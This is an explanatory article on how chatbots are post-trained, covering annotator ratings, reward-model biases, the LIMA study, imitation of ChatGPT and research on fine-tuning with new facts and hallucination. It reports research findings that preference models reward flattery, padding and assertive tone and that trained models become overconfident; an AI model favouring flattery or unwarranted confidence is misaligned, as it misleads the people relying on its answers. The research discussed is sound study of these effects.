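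Scores have an advantage over demonstrations for removing a habit, such as using emojis. A demonstration without emojis shows one acceptable reply, and the model needs many such examples to learn that emojis are unwelcome. The contrast is much clearer when two replies differ mainly in their emojis and the one with fewer scores 6 while the other scores 3.

### Changing rules and unreliable ratings

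The annotator who spoke to 404 Media said that Project Lily's guidelines change frequently and have sometimes contradicted one another. A GlobalLogic worker made a similar complaint about Google, saying the rules there changed too quickly for annotators to apply consistently.

Such changes make scores from different months harder to compare. If OpenAI tightens its rule on emojis in August, a reply that earned a 6 in July may earn only a 4 in September, which would lower the monthly average even if the replies were no worse. Comparisons between versions of a reply within one task are safer, because the same person rates them under the same guide. But they don't help when the guide contradicts itself, because one annotator may follow the first rule and another the second, and the model is then trained on a mixture of both.

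In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, published on 22 September, Cox (2026) reported that contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for using AI to do their work. The report covers various projects, some with more than 10,000 contractors, and does not tie the dismissals to Project Lily. Two of the three contractors interviewed about this work said that people had been dismissed or removed for using AI. One admitted using AI and shared what they said was a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, said that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task, but did not say how many people it had dismissed.

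One internal OpenAI document covers the people who check other contractors' work. They may not use AI, even for grammar or translation, or AI detectors, which the document describes as unreliable. To spot AI use, they look for repetitive words, heavy use of dashes and suspiciously fast work, and they must not tell the annotator what made them suspicious. These signs are also unreliable, since someone who works quickly and uses many dashes would show two of them without using AI.

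Cox warns of model collapse, in which models get worse as they train on text that other models wrote. IBTimes Australia, in *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, notes that the contractors' accounts do not prove that this is happening at OpenAI. Where annotators only give scores, the more immediate problem is that a chatbot's judgement replaces a person's. Lambert's estimates suggest that OpenAI could get such a judgement far more cheaply without the contractor. A chatbot may well also give good scores to the stock phrasing that annotators are supposed to mark down.

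A fourth contractor, who has worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. They doubted this made much difference among hundreds of other annotators, and a calculation partly supports them. Suppose 80% of careful annotators prefer reply A to reply B. A reward model that fits their choices exactly gives A a lead of $\log(0.8/0.2)$, or 1.39 points. The lead changes as follows if one annotator in ten behaves differently.

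| Behaviour of one annotator in ten | Share of choices for A | A's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses carefully | 80% | 1.39 |
| Chooses at random | 77% | 1.21 |
| Picks the reply they think worse | 74% | 1.05 |

The reward model learns a weaker preference, but it still scores A higher. Adding annotators does not correct a bias that most of them share.

### Length, format and confidence

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo looked for such biases in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023). They asked annotators to give answers an overall score and, separately, to identify particular kinds of error. The overall scores reflected many of these errors but gave too little weight to factual ones. They also had models write answers in more and less assertive tones. The tone distorted how accurate the answers seemed to annotators, who were less likely to notice factual errors in assertive answers. The paper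 also offers preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models disproportionately more assertive.

This is a problem for a guide that focuses on style. The sentence "Australia's parliament moved to Canberra in 1930" is false, but it is restrained and professional, with no flattery, emojis or claims to human experience. A rule against "AI-speak" could even make such an error harder to notice if it leads the model to remove a justified hedge.

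Some biases grow stronger after annotation. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues studied preference models, which include reward models like InstructGPT's. They made pairs of answers, one of which exaggerated a single feature: length, list-like structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. The preference models favoured the exaggerated version in more than 60% of cases, and their choices differed from human judgements in about 40%. On average, these features correlated slightly negatively with people's preferences but positively with those of a strong reward model.

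So annotators can dislike padding and still help train a reward model that favours it. If the better answers in the training data also tend to be longer, the reward model may learn to reward length itself. Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the bias by training on additional pairs in which the exaggerated version was labelled as worse. Project Lily's annotators could produce similar pairs when they see two versions with the same content and give a lower score to the one with more flattery or emojis.

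## LIMA: what a thousand chosen answers can change

OpenAI trained InstructGPT on nearly 13,000 demonstrations and on rankings for about 33,000 prompts. A year later, a team based mostly at Meta tried to make an assistant from exactly 1,000 demonstrations and no rankings (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023, *LIMA*). They fine-tuned LLaMA, a Meta base model with 65 billion weights, and called the result LIMA, for "Less Is More for Alignment". "Alignment" here means all the training that turns a base model into an assistant, including SFT and preference training.

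### The thousand examples

The researchers wanted answers that resembled one another in style and prompts that differed as much as possible. They drew on the following sources.

| Source | Examples | Average answer (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 530 |
| wikiHow | 200 | 1,811 |
| Reddit's WritingPrompts forum | 150 | 274 |
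| Super-Natural Instructions, a set of academic tasks | 50 | 92 |
| The researchers themselves | 200 | 334 |

Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer forums where readers vote on the answers. The researchers took highly rated questions from many forums and kept the top answer if its score was at least 10. They dropped answers that were very short or long, used the first person, or referred to other answers. They used the titles of wikiHow articles as prompts and the text as answers, changing the usual opening, "This article", to "The following answer". They chose the Reddit examples by hand because the most popular replies there are often jokes.

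Internet users wrote most of LIMA's demonstrations, and on Stack Exchange, readers' votes partly took the place of annotators' ratings. In their own answers, the researchers usually acknowledged the question before answering it, a format that had improved results in early trials. Thirteen of their prompts were toxic or malicious, and for these they wrote answers that refused some or all of the request and explained why.

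One of the prompts in LIMA is a request for an interesting fact about geography. The answer opens with "Here are some interesting facts about geography", followed by a bulleted list that starts with Bhutan's claim to be the only carbon-negative country. SFT trains the model to reproduce all of this, but probably only one of the thousand answers mentions Bhutan's carbon emissions, while hundreds reinforce the habit of giving a direct, orderly reply.

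As with InstructGPT, the model's answers kept improving after its predictions of held-out text started getting worse. The researchers therefore chose the final version by hand, using 50 further prompts.

### How LIMA compared with other chatbots

The main test had 300 new prompts. A second group of researchers wrote 230 of them, and the other 70 came from Reddit. Annotators saw LIMA's answer beside another model's and either picked the better one or said that neither was significantly better.

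| Opponent (April 2023 version) | LIMA's answer preferred or tied |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's DaVinci003, trained with RLHF | 65% |
| Google's Bard | 58% |
| Anthropic's Claude | 46% |
| OpenAI's GPT-4 | 43% |

The figures include ties, which makes LIMA look somewhat better. Annotators preferred GPT-4's answer outright in 57% of cases. These opponents, all long since superseded, also had different base models from LIMA's, so the comparisons do not isolate the effect of fine-tuning. A fifth comparison comes closer to isolating it. The researchers fine-tuned the same 65-billion-weight LLaMA on Alpaca's 52,000 examples, and annotators tended to prefer LIMA.

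The researchers also graded 50 of LIMA's answers themselves. They rated half excellent and found that six failed to do what the prompt asked. For 43 of these prompts, the training set contained an example with a somewhat similar format. On 20 prompts without such an example, 45% of answers were excellent and 20% failed, which suggests that LIMA could handle unfamiliar requests, though the sample is small. Zhou and colleagues also concede that the group that wrote the training prompts and the group that wrote the test prompts had talked enough to share some assumptions.

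### Quality, variety and quantity

The researchers fine-tuned a smaller LLaMA, with 7 billion weights, on different sets of examples to find out which features of the data mattered. ChatGPT graded the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6.

To test variety, LIMA compared 2,000 examples from Stack Exchange with 2,000 from wikiHow, where every prompt is a "how to" question. Stack Exchange gave significantly better results, although the two sites also differ in other ways. To test quality, LIMA compared filtered with unfiltered Stack Exchange answers, and filtering raised the average grade by half a point. To test quantity, LIMA kept doubling the number of filtered examples until it reached 16 times the original number, and the grade stopped improving.

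These results tell us less about knowledge because of how the answers were graded. None of the six grade descriptions mentions accuracy, and the top grade requires headings, bullet points or numbered lists, so an orderly but false answer could earn a 6. The filters selected for style as well as for readers' votes. The experiments are therefore good evidence that extra examples soon stop making answers *look* more helpful, but they could easily have missed a change in how many answers were true.

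LIMA was first trained only on single exchanges, and it failed on 15 of 42 turns in longer conversations. After the researchers retrained it with 30 added dialogues, it failed on 1 of 46 turns, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%.

In the other test, the researchers added six training examples with a prescribed structure, such as a product page with set headings. They then asked for a coffee shop's marketing plan with five named parts, including a target audience and a timeline with a budget. Without the added examples, the model wrote an executive summary for an invented business, the Java Jolt Coffee Bar in Pittsburgh, and mostly ignored the requested parts. With them, it covered all five in order, although no training example contained a marketing plan. The paper illustrates this improvement with two prompts and gives no success rate. Six examples are unlikely to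 have taught the model about marketing, so they probably taught it to arrange what it could already write under the requested headings.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues explain their results with the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that "a model's knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". On this view, a base model might continue a question in many ways, and alignment makes it give the helpful reply.

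The researchers then infer that if alignment is largely about style, a rather small set of examples should be enough. This claim is about how much data is needed, which is a separate question from where the model's knowledge comes from. A model might acquire all its mathematics in pretraining and still need 100,000 worked solutions before it used that mathematics reliably. It might also satisfy annotators after a thousand examples and still learn new facts from the next million.

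LIMA's experiments most directly test the effect of the number of examples. They show only indirectly where the model's knowledge comes from. A thousand answers could hardly contain everything the model needed to know for 300 varied prompts, so most of that knowledge must have come from pretraining.

### Which words change

A more direct method is to compare a finished chatbot with its base model, one token at a time. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had Llama 2's chat version answer 1,000 prompts, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the prompt and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the chatbot's next token.

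The chatbot's token came first in that ranking at 77.7% of positions and in the top three at 92.2%. In two other pairs of models, where the tuned model had been through SFT without RLHF, the top-three share was also more than 92%. Many of the tokens that had moved up expressed style or caution, such as "Thank", "However", "Here" and "cannot". In one answer, the base model also ranked first most of the tokens in the key word, "Chihuahua", and in the details of the dog's weight and length. The two models differed most at the start of an answer and agreed more as it went on.

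These figures fit the hypothesis, but the method helps the base model considerably by giving it the chatbot's preceding text at every position. After "Great question! The capital of Australia is", almost any language model will continue with "Canberra". Without that text, the base model might have started another quiz question. Even with this help, its top choice would differ from the chatbot's at about 22 positions in a 100-token answer.

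Counting changed tokens also treats large and small changes alike. If alignment corrected one digit in a date, a single token might change. If it put "cannot" near the start of a reply, the count would hardly rise, even though the reader might get no facts at all.

Lin and colleagues then tried to get assistant-like answers from base models without fine-tuning them. Their method, URIAL, puts about a thousand tokens of general instructions and three example exchanges before the user's question. GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth, engagement and safety. With this prompt, the base model Mistral 7B averaged 4.63, against 4.44 for the version its developer had fine-tuned. The 70-billion-weight Llama 2 base model averaged 4.74 with the prompt, and its chat version averaged 4.67. For the weaker 7-billion-weight Llama 2, the chat version scored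 higher than the prompted base model, 4.47 to 4.33.

So for two of the three base models, a prompt brought out at least as much as the developer's training had, as rated by other models. The researchers say that coding, mathematics and tasks where a model acts on its own may still need training. They also found a case where SFT seemed to have done harm. When asked whether Facebook had changed its name, the base Mistral with the prompt correctly gave the new name, Meta, while the fine-tuned version denied any change. The researchers suspect forgetting, but one wrong answer cannot show whether the fact was gone from the weights or the model had just stopped producing it.

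### Retraining only the output layer

Another way to separate style from substance is to restrict which weights can change. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) froze all of the base Llama 2 except the output layer, which turns the final activations into scores for the next token. They then adjusted that layer to match the finished chatbot's probabilities as closely as possible. They call what the layer can learn "superficial knowledge", since it changes the choice of words but leaves the earlier processing unchanged.

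The table shows accuracy on school mathematics problems and, for TruthfulQA, the share of answers that were both true and informative.

| Model and test | Base model | Output layer retrained | Finished chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, mathematics | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| 13B, mathematics | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| 7B, TruthfulQA | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| 13B, TruthfulQA | 23% | 55% | 71% |

Across the two sizes, the retrained layer recovered 58% of the chatbot's improvement in mathematics and 78% on TruthfulQA. It also removed toxic and harmful answers as completely as the full training had. However, the TruthfulQA result rests on no more than 100 unseen questions, because the researchers trained on 717 of the test's 817.

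In one of the mathematics problems, a customer buys three dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 a dozen and six dozen small cheesecakes at $55 a dozen. The base model added the three prices and answered $203. With the new output layer, it introduced the problem in a full sentence and correctly worked out the cost of each item as $204, $160 and $330, but incorrectly added these up to $894. The finished chatbot laid out the same steps and reached the right total, $694.

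Chen and colleagues take the wrong sum as a sign that reasoning needs changes deeper in the network. The example also shows that a change of style can improve an answer's content by bringing out an ability. The base model had ignored the quantities, but with the new layer it wrote out three correct multiplications, which it must already have been able to do.

Some evidence also suggests that pretraining keeps its influence after full SFT. Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026), in *The Magic Correlations*, pretrained small models on nine mixtures of data and then gave them all the same SFT. On tests of science and common sense, the mixtures that produced the best scores before SFT tended to do so afterwards, though the pattern was weaker on tests of meaning and paraphrase.

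### Imitating ChatGPT

If fine-tuning mainly teaches style, a weak model should be able to sound like a strong one without knowing as much. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this by fine-tuning base models (GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA) on ChatGPT's answers. Most of the data came from conversations that users posted online, and the largest training set had 150 million tokens.

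About 70 annotators compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts. They judged roughly 70% of the best imitation model's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. The researchers then tested the models on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people had typed into Google.

| Base model | Before fine-tuning | After ChatGPT conversations | After short factual questions and answers |
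|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. Training on its conversations had made the models seem nearly equal to it, but their scores on facts had fallen further behind. Lost knowledge may not explain the whole fall, because the test gives credit only for an exact match and so penalises chatty answers. Gudibande and colleagues also suspect that the conversational training data conflicts with the tests. For the same reason, the gains in the last column may partly reflect practice in giving short answers, since they came from 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of the test.

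The imitation models copied style much more successfully. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base LLaMA also did so 13% of the time, the most heavily trained imitation model 81%, and ChatGPT itself, when asked again, 83%. According to GPT-4, 57% of the base model's answers had an authoritative tone, and training on 20 million tokens of imitation data raised this to 99%.

An imitation model can copy the format of ChatGPT's answers without matching their accuracy. When asked how one method of reinforcement learning improves on an older one, both models wrote an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct. The researchers judged the imitation's answer completely inaccurate, but a reader would need to know the subject to notice. This fits what Hosking and his co-authors found about assertive answers.

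More imitation data did little to raise the ratings, whereas a larger base model raised both the ratings and the factual scores. This supports the claim that knowledge comes mainly from pretraining. It also weakens LIMA's human comparison as evidence about knowledge, because LIMA's annotators also just chose the better of two answers. Gudibande and colleagues also warn that copying a better-informed model may teach a weaker one to guess.

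### Mathematics after a thousand examples

The most direct challenge to LIMA's corollary used LIMA's own data. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on the thousand LIMA examples and another on a thousand school mathematics problems. On new school mathematics problems, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the mathematics copy 46.5%. When GPT-4o judged which answers were better, using LIMA's own instructions, it chose the LIMA copy's in 84.4% of cases and the mathematics copy's in 0.24%. A judge that compares answers can therefore favour a model that gets far more of them wrong.

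The researchers also varied the number of examples. In mathematics, coding and other tasks, accuracy $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ roughly as

$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

where $b$ depends on the model and the task. If $b$ were 4, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.8. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors continued to fall.

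These results are strong evidence against the idea that a few examples are enough for every task. They are weaker evidence about where abilities come from. Thousands of worked solutions may teach a model to reason in new ways or to use more reliably what it learned in pretraining, and Raghavendra and colleagues allow for both. They also take the hypothesis to mean that a small number of examples brings a model to its best performance on a task. Zhou and colleagues made a weaker claim in LIMA, writing only that a small set could tune a model "sufficiently".

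### Counting the bits

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) argue in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* that such disputes arise because the hypothesis was stated without definitions of "knowledge", "capabilities" or a "subdistribution of formats". They propose measuring how much information someone must add to a model before it performs a task well.

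A task, in their definition, consists of the possible inputs, the probability of each, and a rule for scoring the outputs. Its complexity at a target score $\delta$ is the length of the shortest computer program that reaches that score. Without a language model, a program that solves school mathematics problems would have to be very long, because it would need to cope with ordinary English as well as arithmetic. But suppose the program may use a model's weights, $\theta$, and these do not count towards its length. The complexity is then

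$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

Here $P_\theta$ is a program $P$ with access to the weights, and $\text{score}_T$ is its average score on task $T$. In these terms, the hypothesis is that many tasks complex on their own become simple with a pretrained model.

Nobody can compute the shortest program for certain. The researchers can only write programs that work, and the true minimum may be lower than the shortest one they find. They tried three kinds:

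- Some programs contain a compressed prompt with instructions or examples, as in Lin and colleagues' method.
- Others contain compressed training examples, and fine-tune the model on them before answering. LIMA fits this pattern.
- Others contain a small set of extra weights, trained in advance and ready to attach to the model.

Only the information a program carries adds to its length. The program may train the model for hours, but that computing time does not count, and neither do standard software libraries.

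The researchers applied the measure to SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, and to two sizes of Olmo 3, all taken from the end of the first stage of pretraining. Without help, none of the three solved more than 29.6% of the school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes, about the size of a short paragraph of plain text) raised the largest, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. For translation from English to French, 3,992 bits raised the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations.

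These lengths limit what the adaptation could have taught. Even well compressed, 545 bytes cannot hold a course in arithmetic, so nearly everything the model used to solve the problems must already have been in its weights. Such a length is stronger evidence of where an ability came from than the number of examples, since one example may carry much more information than another.

The measure is also consistent with Raghavendra and colleagues' finding. Raising Olmo 3 32B from 72.2% to 78.4% took about 151 kilobytes, some 275 times as much information, and even longer programs hardly helped. Early gains can take little information and later ones much more, so the target score matters. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also reject retraining only the output layer as a test of what is superficial. When they tried it, they got a long program and a low score, and they see no reason why easily adapted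 knowledge should be limited to what one layer can extract.

They then compared models at different stages of training. With random weights, the 7-billion-weight Olmo never scored above 1.1% in mathematics, whatever program they gave it. After pretraining it could reach 67.6%, but only with a program of about 5 million bits, or 625 kilobytes. After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits made little further difference. On this account, post-training shortens the program needed to reach a good score that pretraining has already made possible.

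Post-training also raised the best score, in SmolLM3's case from 58.4% to 82.8%. That is a large gain if post-training only selects a format. A longer program might have got the same score from the pretrained model, since it could include the post-training data, but it would hardly count as short. Both models were also post-trained on the mathematics test's training problems, which may explain some of the effect.

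The researchers chose not to set a threshold for how short a program must be, or how high it must score, before adaptation counts as superficial under the new definition. They report the whole curve of length against score instead. Their main tasks are mathematics, translation and following instructions, so it remains open how the measure would turn out for closed-book question answering. For that task, a program would have to contain every fact that the base model lacked. A short program could retrieve the date of parliament's move to Canberra if the date were already in the weights, but a program that had to supply thousands of missing dates would be long.

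## PaLM 2: training on facts the model does not know

LIMA's thousand answers worked because the base model already had most of the knowledge it needed. Demonstrations can also contain facts that the model lacks. If a model has never learned when Australia's parliament moved to Canberra, a demonstration that gives the year may teach it the date, but it may also teach the model to state a year even when it doesn't know one. Gudibande and his co-authors warned of this when they trained small models on ChatGPT's answers, but they did not test it. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested it on PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*

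### Four grades of knowledge

The questions came from EntityQuestions, a dataset built on the database Wikidata, which stores facts as a subject, a relation and an object. For example, the fact that Paris is in France becomes the question "Where is Paris located?" with the answer "France". For training, the researchers used twelve relations, such as birthplace, spouse, record label and capital.

To find out which facts PaLM 2-S already knew, the researchers asked it every question 170 times. A base model needs some sign that it should answer, so each prompt began with four example questions and answers about the same relation. They made ten prompts per question, each with different examples. For each prompt they took one greedy answer, in which the model always picks its most probable token, and 16 sampled answers, in which it draws tokens at random but favours probable ones.

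| Grade | Rule | Example question | Correct answer | Some of the model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Every greedy answer is correct | Who founded Science of Mind? | Ernest Holmes | Ernest Holmes |
| MaybeKnown | Some greedy answers are correct | What is the capital of Toledo District? | Punta Gorda | Belmopan, Punta Gorda |
| WeaklyKnown | No greedy answer is correct, but some sampled ones are | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? | Journalist | Film director, actor, musician, journalist |
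| Unknown | No answer is correct | Where is Benedict located? | Hubbard County | Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington, Texas |

About 24% of the facts were HighlyKnown, 23% MaybeKnown, 17% WeaklyKnown and 36% Unknown.

The researchers counted an answer as correct only if it matched the stored one exactly. The stored location for Benedict was Hubbard County, so "Minnesota" would have been marked wrong, even though the county is in Minnesota. They checked 100 answers that failed to match and found that 90 were wrong, while the other 10 were paraphrases or differed in precision. A later check supported the Unknown grade, because the model never got more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions right, whatever the researchers trained it on.

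### Same size, different mixtures

Every training set contained 6,142 questions with their answers. The researchers varied the share of Unknown examples from none to all and kept the balance of relations the same. Because the sets were all the same size, no model could do better just by seeing more examples.

The researchers trained each model for 50 passes over its data, enough for it to learn every example, and tested it after each pass. They also recorded its score under early stopping, which means keeping the version that does best on a separate set of questions. That version appeared after five to ten passes.

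The test questions used the same relations as the training data but shared no subjects or answers with it, so a model had to answer them from what it had learned in pretraining. It would still get questions about facts it had never learned wrong after fine-tuning. If one fine-tuned model scored lower than another, the difference therefore had to come mostly from questions the base model could answer. Gekhman and colleagues count failures on these questions as hallucinations. Their measure does not distinguish facts that training has erased from facts that the model still holds but no longer produces.

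PaLM 2-S learned the Unknown examples much more slowly than the Known ones (the other three grades together). At early stopping, it had learned most of the Known examples and few of the Unknown. Removing the Unknown examples from the training set hardly changed the score at that point, but after 50 passes they had done a great deal of harm. By then, a training set that was half Known and half Unknown gave worse results than its 3,071 Known examples alone.

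### The fitted formula

To measure the effect, the researchers fitted a line to the results from all mixtures after every pass:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3 \times \frac{N_{\text{Known}}}{|D|} - 8.3 \times \frac{N_{\text{Unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Accuracy is the percentage of test questions answered correctly, and $|D|$ is the size of the training set. $N_{\text{Known}}$ and $N_{\text{Unknown}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has fitted, meaning that it now gives the answer in the training data. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy.

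For the half-and-half dataset, the formula predicts a score of 36.9 + 7.3 × 0.5, or about 40.6%, when the model has fitted all the Known examples and none of the Unknown. Once the model has fitted the Unknown half too, the predicted score falls by 8.3 × 0.5 points to about 36.4%. The measured scores were 43.0% under early stopping and 38.8% after 50 passes. Both predictions are more than two points too low, but the formula predicts the size of the fall almost exactly.

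The decline that the formula attributes to new facts could instead come from long training, because the model learns those facts late. This is unlikely, since the models trained without Unknown examples went through as many passes and barely declined.

Accuracy also fell on seven relations that the researchers had kept out of training, such as who founded a company or wrote a book. For these, the formula's two coefficients were +3.2 and −3.0, so learning the locations of unfamiliar places made the model somewhat worse at naming founders. The largest loss was about 6 points, compared with 14 on the relations used in training.

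### Facts the model half knows

To test whether the facts the model knows best are the safest to train on, Gekhman and colleagues trained it on one grade of fact at a time, again with 6,142 examples. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Training examples | All questions, early stopping | All questions, 50 passes | MaybeKnown questions, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 | 40.0 | 60.1 |
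| MaybeKnown | 43.6 | 43.2 | 69.9 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 | 35.4 | 59.2 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 52.9 |
| Natural mixture | 43.5 | 41.8 | 67.6 |

Training on MaybeKnown examples gave better results than training on HighlyKnown ones. Most of the advantage came from MaybeKnown test questions, with almost no loss of accuracy on HighlyKnown questions, where both models scored above 98%. Perhaps a model trained only on facts it always recalls gets no practice in producing the ones it recalls some of the time.

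This result complicates the superficial alignment hypothesis. All the training sets had the same format, so format cannot explain why one was better. The model learned Unknown facts slowly, which supports the claim that knowledge comes mainly from pretraining, but the choice of examples still affected how much of that knowledge it could use.

The worst case was a model trained for 50 passes on Unknown facts alone. It answered 55.8% of the HighlyKnown questions correctly, down from 95.6% under early stopping. The base model had got these questions right in all ten greedy answers.

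In a further experiment, the researchers took the half-and-half dataset and changed the answer to every Unknown question to "I don't know". With early stopping, the retrained model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, and that accuracy did not fall with longer training. It therefore answered about 36% of all the questions correctly, compared with 43% for the model that answered everything. The refusals prevented many errors, but the model also refused some questions it could have answered correctly.

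### Guessing, lack of room, or interference

There are three main explanations of why training a model on new facts makes it less accurate on old ones. The first is that SFT teaches the model to guess, because every demonstration supplies an answer, even when the model has nothing to recall. The second is that the network has limited capacity, so new facts replace old ones. The third is interference, in which learning a new fact changes weights that the network also uses for similar old facts.

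Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, designed an experiment to tell these apart. They first reproduced the original effect in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, using 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts. Accuracy on other HighlyKnown facts peaked at 93% and then fell to 78% as the model learned the Unknown ones. When they left out the Unknown facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%. Two larger models showed the same pattern.

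Then the researchers invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some names combined parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The question and the training method were the same for both.

The explanations predict different results. If the model learns a general habit of guessing, codes should cause as much harm as names, since both are unfamiliar to it. If it runs out of capacity, the harm should grow with the number of facts, whatever the places are called. If the cause is interference, names that resemble real ones should cause most of the harm.

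The model learned all the invented facts in every case. Training on a million facts about places with realistic names lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 points. Using codes instead of names never lowered it by more than about 4 points, even with a million facts, which is hard to explain if the network lacked the capacity to store more facts.

In a finer test with 10,000 facts, the researchers replaced one or two pieces of each invented name with fragments of code. Before any fine-tuning, they measured the cosine similarity between the model's activations for these names and those for real cities.

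| Invented place | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random code | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Name with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Name with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Complete name | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of memory. Suppose the network represents each place by a list of numbers, its key $k$, scaled to length 1, and calculates the score of each possible country as a linear function of that key. Training on "Bergadena is in Greece" raises the score of "Greece" for Bergadena by some amount, $\Delta_{\text{Bergadena}}$. The same change in the weights also alters the score of "Greece" for Milan:

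$$\Delta_{\text{Milan}} = \Delta_{\text{Bergadena}} \times (k_{\text{Bergadena}} \cdot k_{\text{Milan}})$$

The product in brackets is the overlap of the two keys, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose training raises the score of "Greece" for Bergadena by 2, and "Italy" led "Greece" by 1 for Milan before training. With an overlap of 0.7, "Greece" gains 1.4 for Milan and overtakes "Italy", provided the score of "Italy" does not change. With an overlap of 0.1, "Greece" gains only 0.2, and the model still places Milan in Italy. Real networks are not linear, so the researchers use this account only to predict which names do more harm, not how much more.

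The experiment is strong evidence against a general habit of guessing, but it does not rule out a narrower one. The model might have learned to give a plausible country for anything that looks like a place name, which training on random codes would not teach it. The invented facts also concerned a single relation, whereas in PaLM 2-S, errors spread to relations absent from training. Gekhman and colleagues took this spread as a sign that the model had learned to answer without relying on its knowledge. Kaplan and colleagues accept that the explanations are not mutually exclusive.

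### Less attention to the name

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, looked for the cause inside the network. They invented 3,000 people, each with a year of birth, a year of death, a university and a subject of study. They continued the pretraining of Qwen 2.5 1.5B on biographies of 2,000 of them, then used half of these 2,000 in SFT and the other half for testing. Because they left the remaining 1,000 out of the pretraining, they could decide which facts were new to the model, whereas Gekhman's group had to estimate this.

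They then replaced the SFT examples for one attribute with examples about unknown people. When they did this for birth year, accuracy on the test people's birth years fell from 54.9% to 25.2%. Accuracy on the other three attributes, for which the training data still contained only known people, fell by about three points or less.

Accuracy depended heavily on the mixture of known and unknown examples within each attribute. When the researchers replaced some of an attribute's known examples with unknown ones and kept the rest, accuracy fell slowly at first. When they also removed the remaining known examples, accuracy fell sharply even with few new facts. The formula for PaLM 2-S cannot account for this difference because it includes only the overall shares of Known and Unknown examples.

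The researchers also measured how much attention the model gave to the person's name just before it produced the answer. As the share of unknown facts in training rose, both attention to the name and accuracy fell. Asked "What major did Darreus Hsiao study?", a model that attends less to the name has to rely more on the other words, which could apply to anyone. It may then give a plausible answer that is really somebody else's major. Apparent guessing could therefore result from interference inside the network.

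If so, errors should spread between questions with similar wording, and they did. Training on unknown facts in one reasoning task, such as deciding whether a person's birth year is odd, reduced accuracy on that task by about 26% on average. Accuracy fell by 17% on tasks with similar wording but a different meaning, such as whether the year is even. It fell by only 7% when the task was the same but the wording was very different.

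It is less certain that weaker attention to the name causes the errors. Dang and colleagues added a penalty that kept the output of the attention layers close to its original state, and accuracy improved on the affected attribute and on real questions from Wikidata. But on the Wikidata questions, attention to the name fell further than it had without the penalty, so the name's share of attention cannot be the whole explanation.

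The order of training also mattered. In one experiment, the researchers trained the model first on unknown facts and then on known ones, which made up 20% of the data. Its accuracy on the invented people came close to that of a model trained only on known facts, and its attention to the names recovered. Shuffling the same examples worked less well.

### Learning new facts without losing old ones

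If interference does the damage, a developer could try to limit it during training. Kaplan and colleagues did this with self-distillation, in which an earlier version of a model guides its later training. They trained the model on known facts for one pass, so that it learned the format, and saved a copy. They then continued with known and new facts together and added a penalty to the usual SFT loss:

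$$L(\theta) + \lambda \sum_{v} p_{\text{old}}(v) \log \frac{p_{\text{old}}(v)}{p_\theta(v)}$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The saved copy gives $v$ the probability $p_{\text{old}}(v)$, and the current model gives it $p_\theta(v)$. The penalty is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more. The researchers averaged it over the positions in the training text, set $\lambda$ to 1, and sharpened both sets before comparing them. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used a similar penalty to keep the chatbot close to its SFT version.

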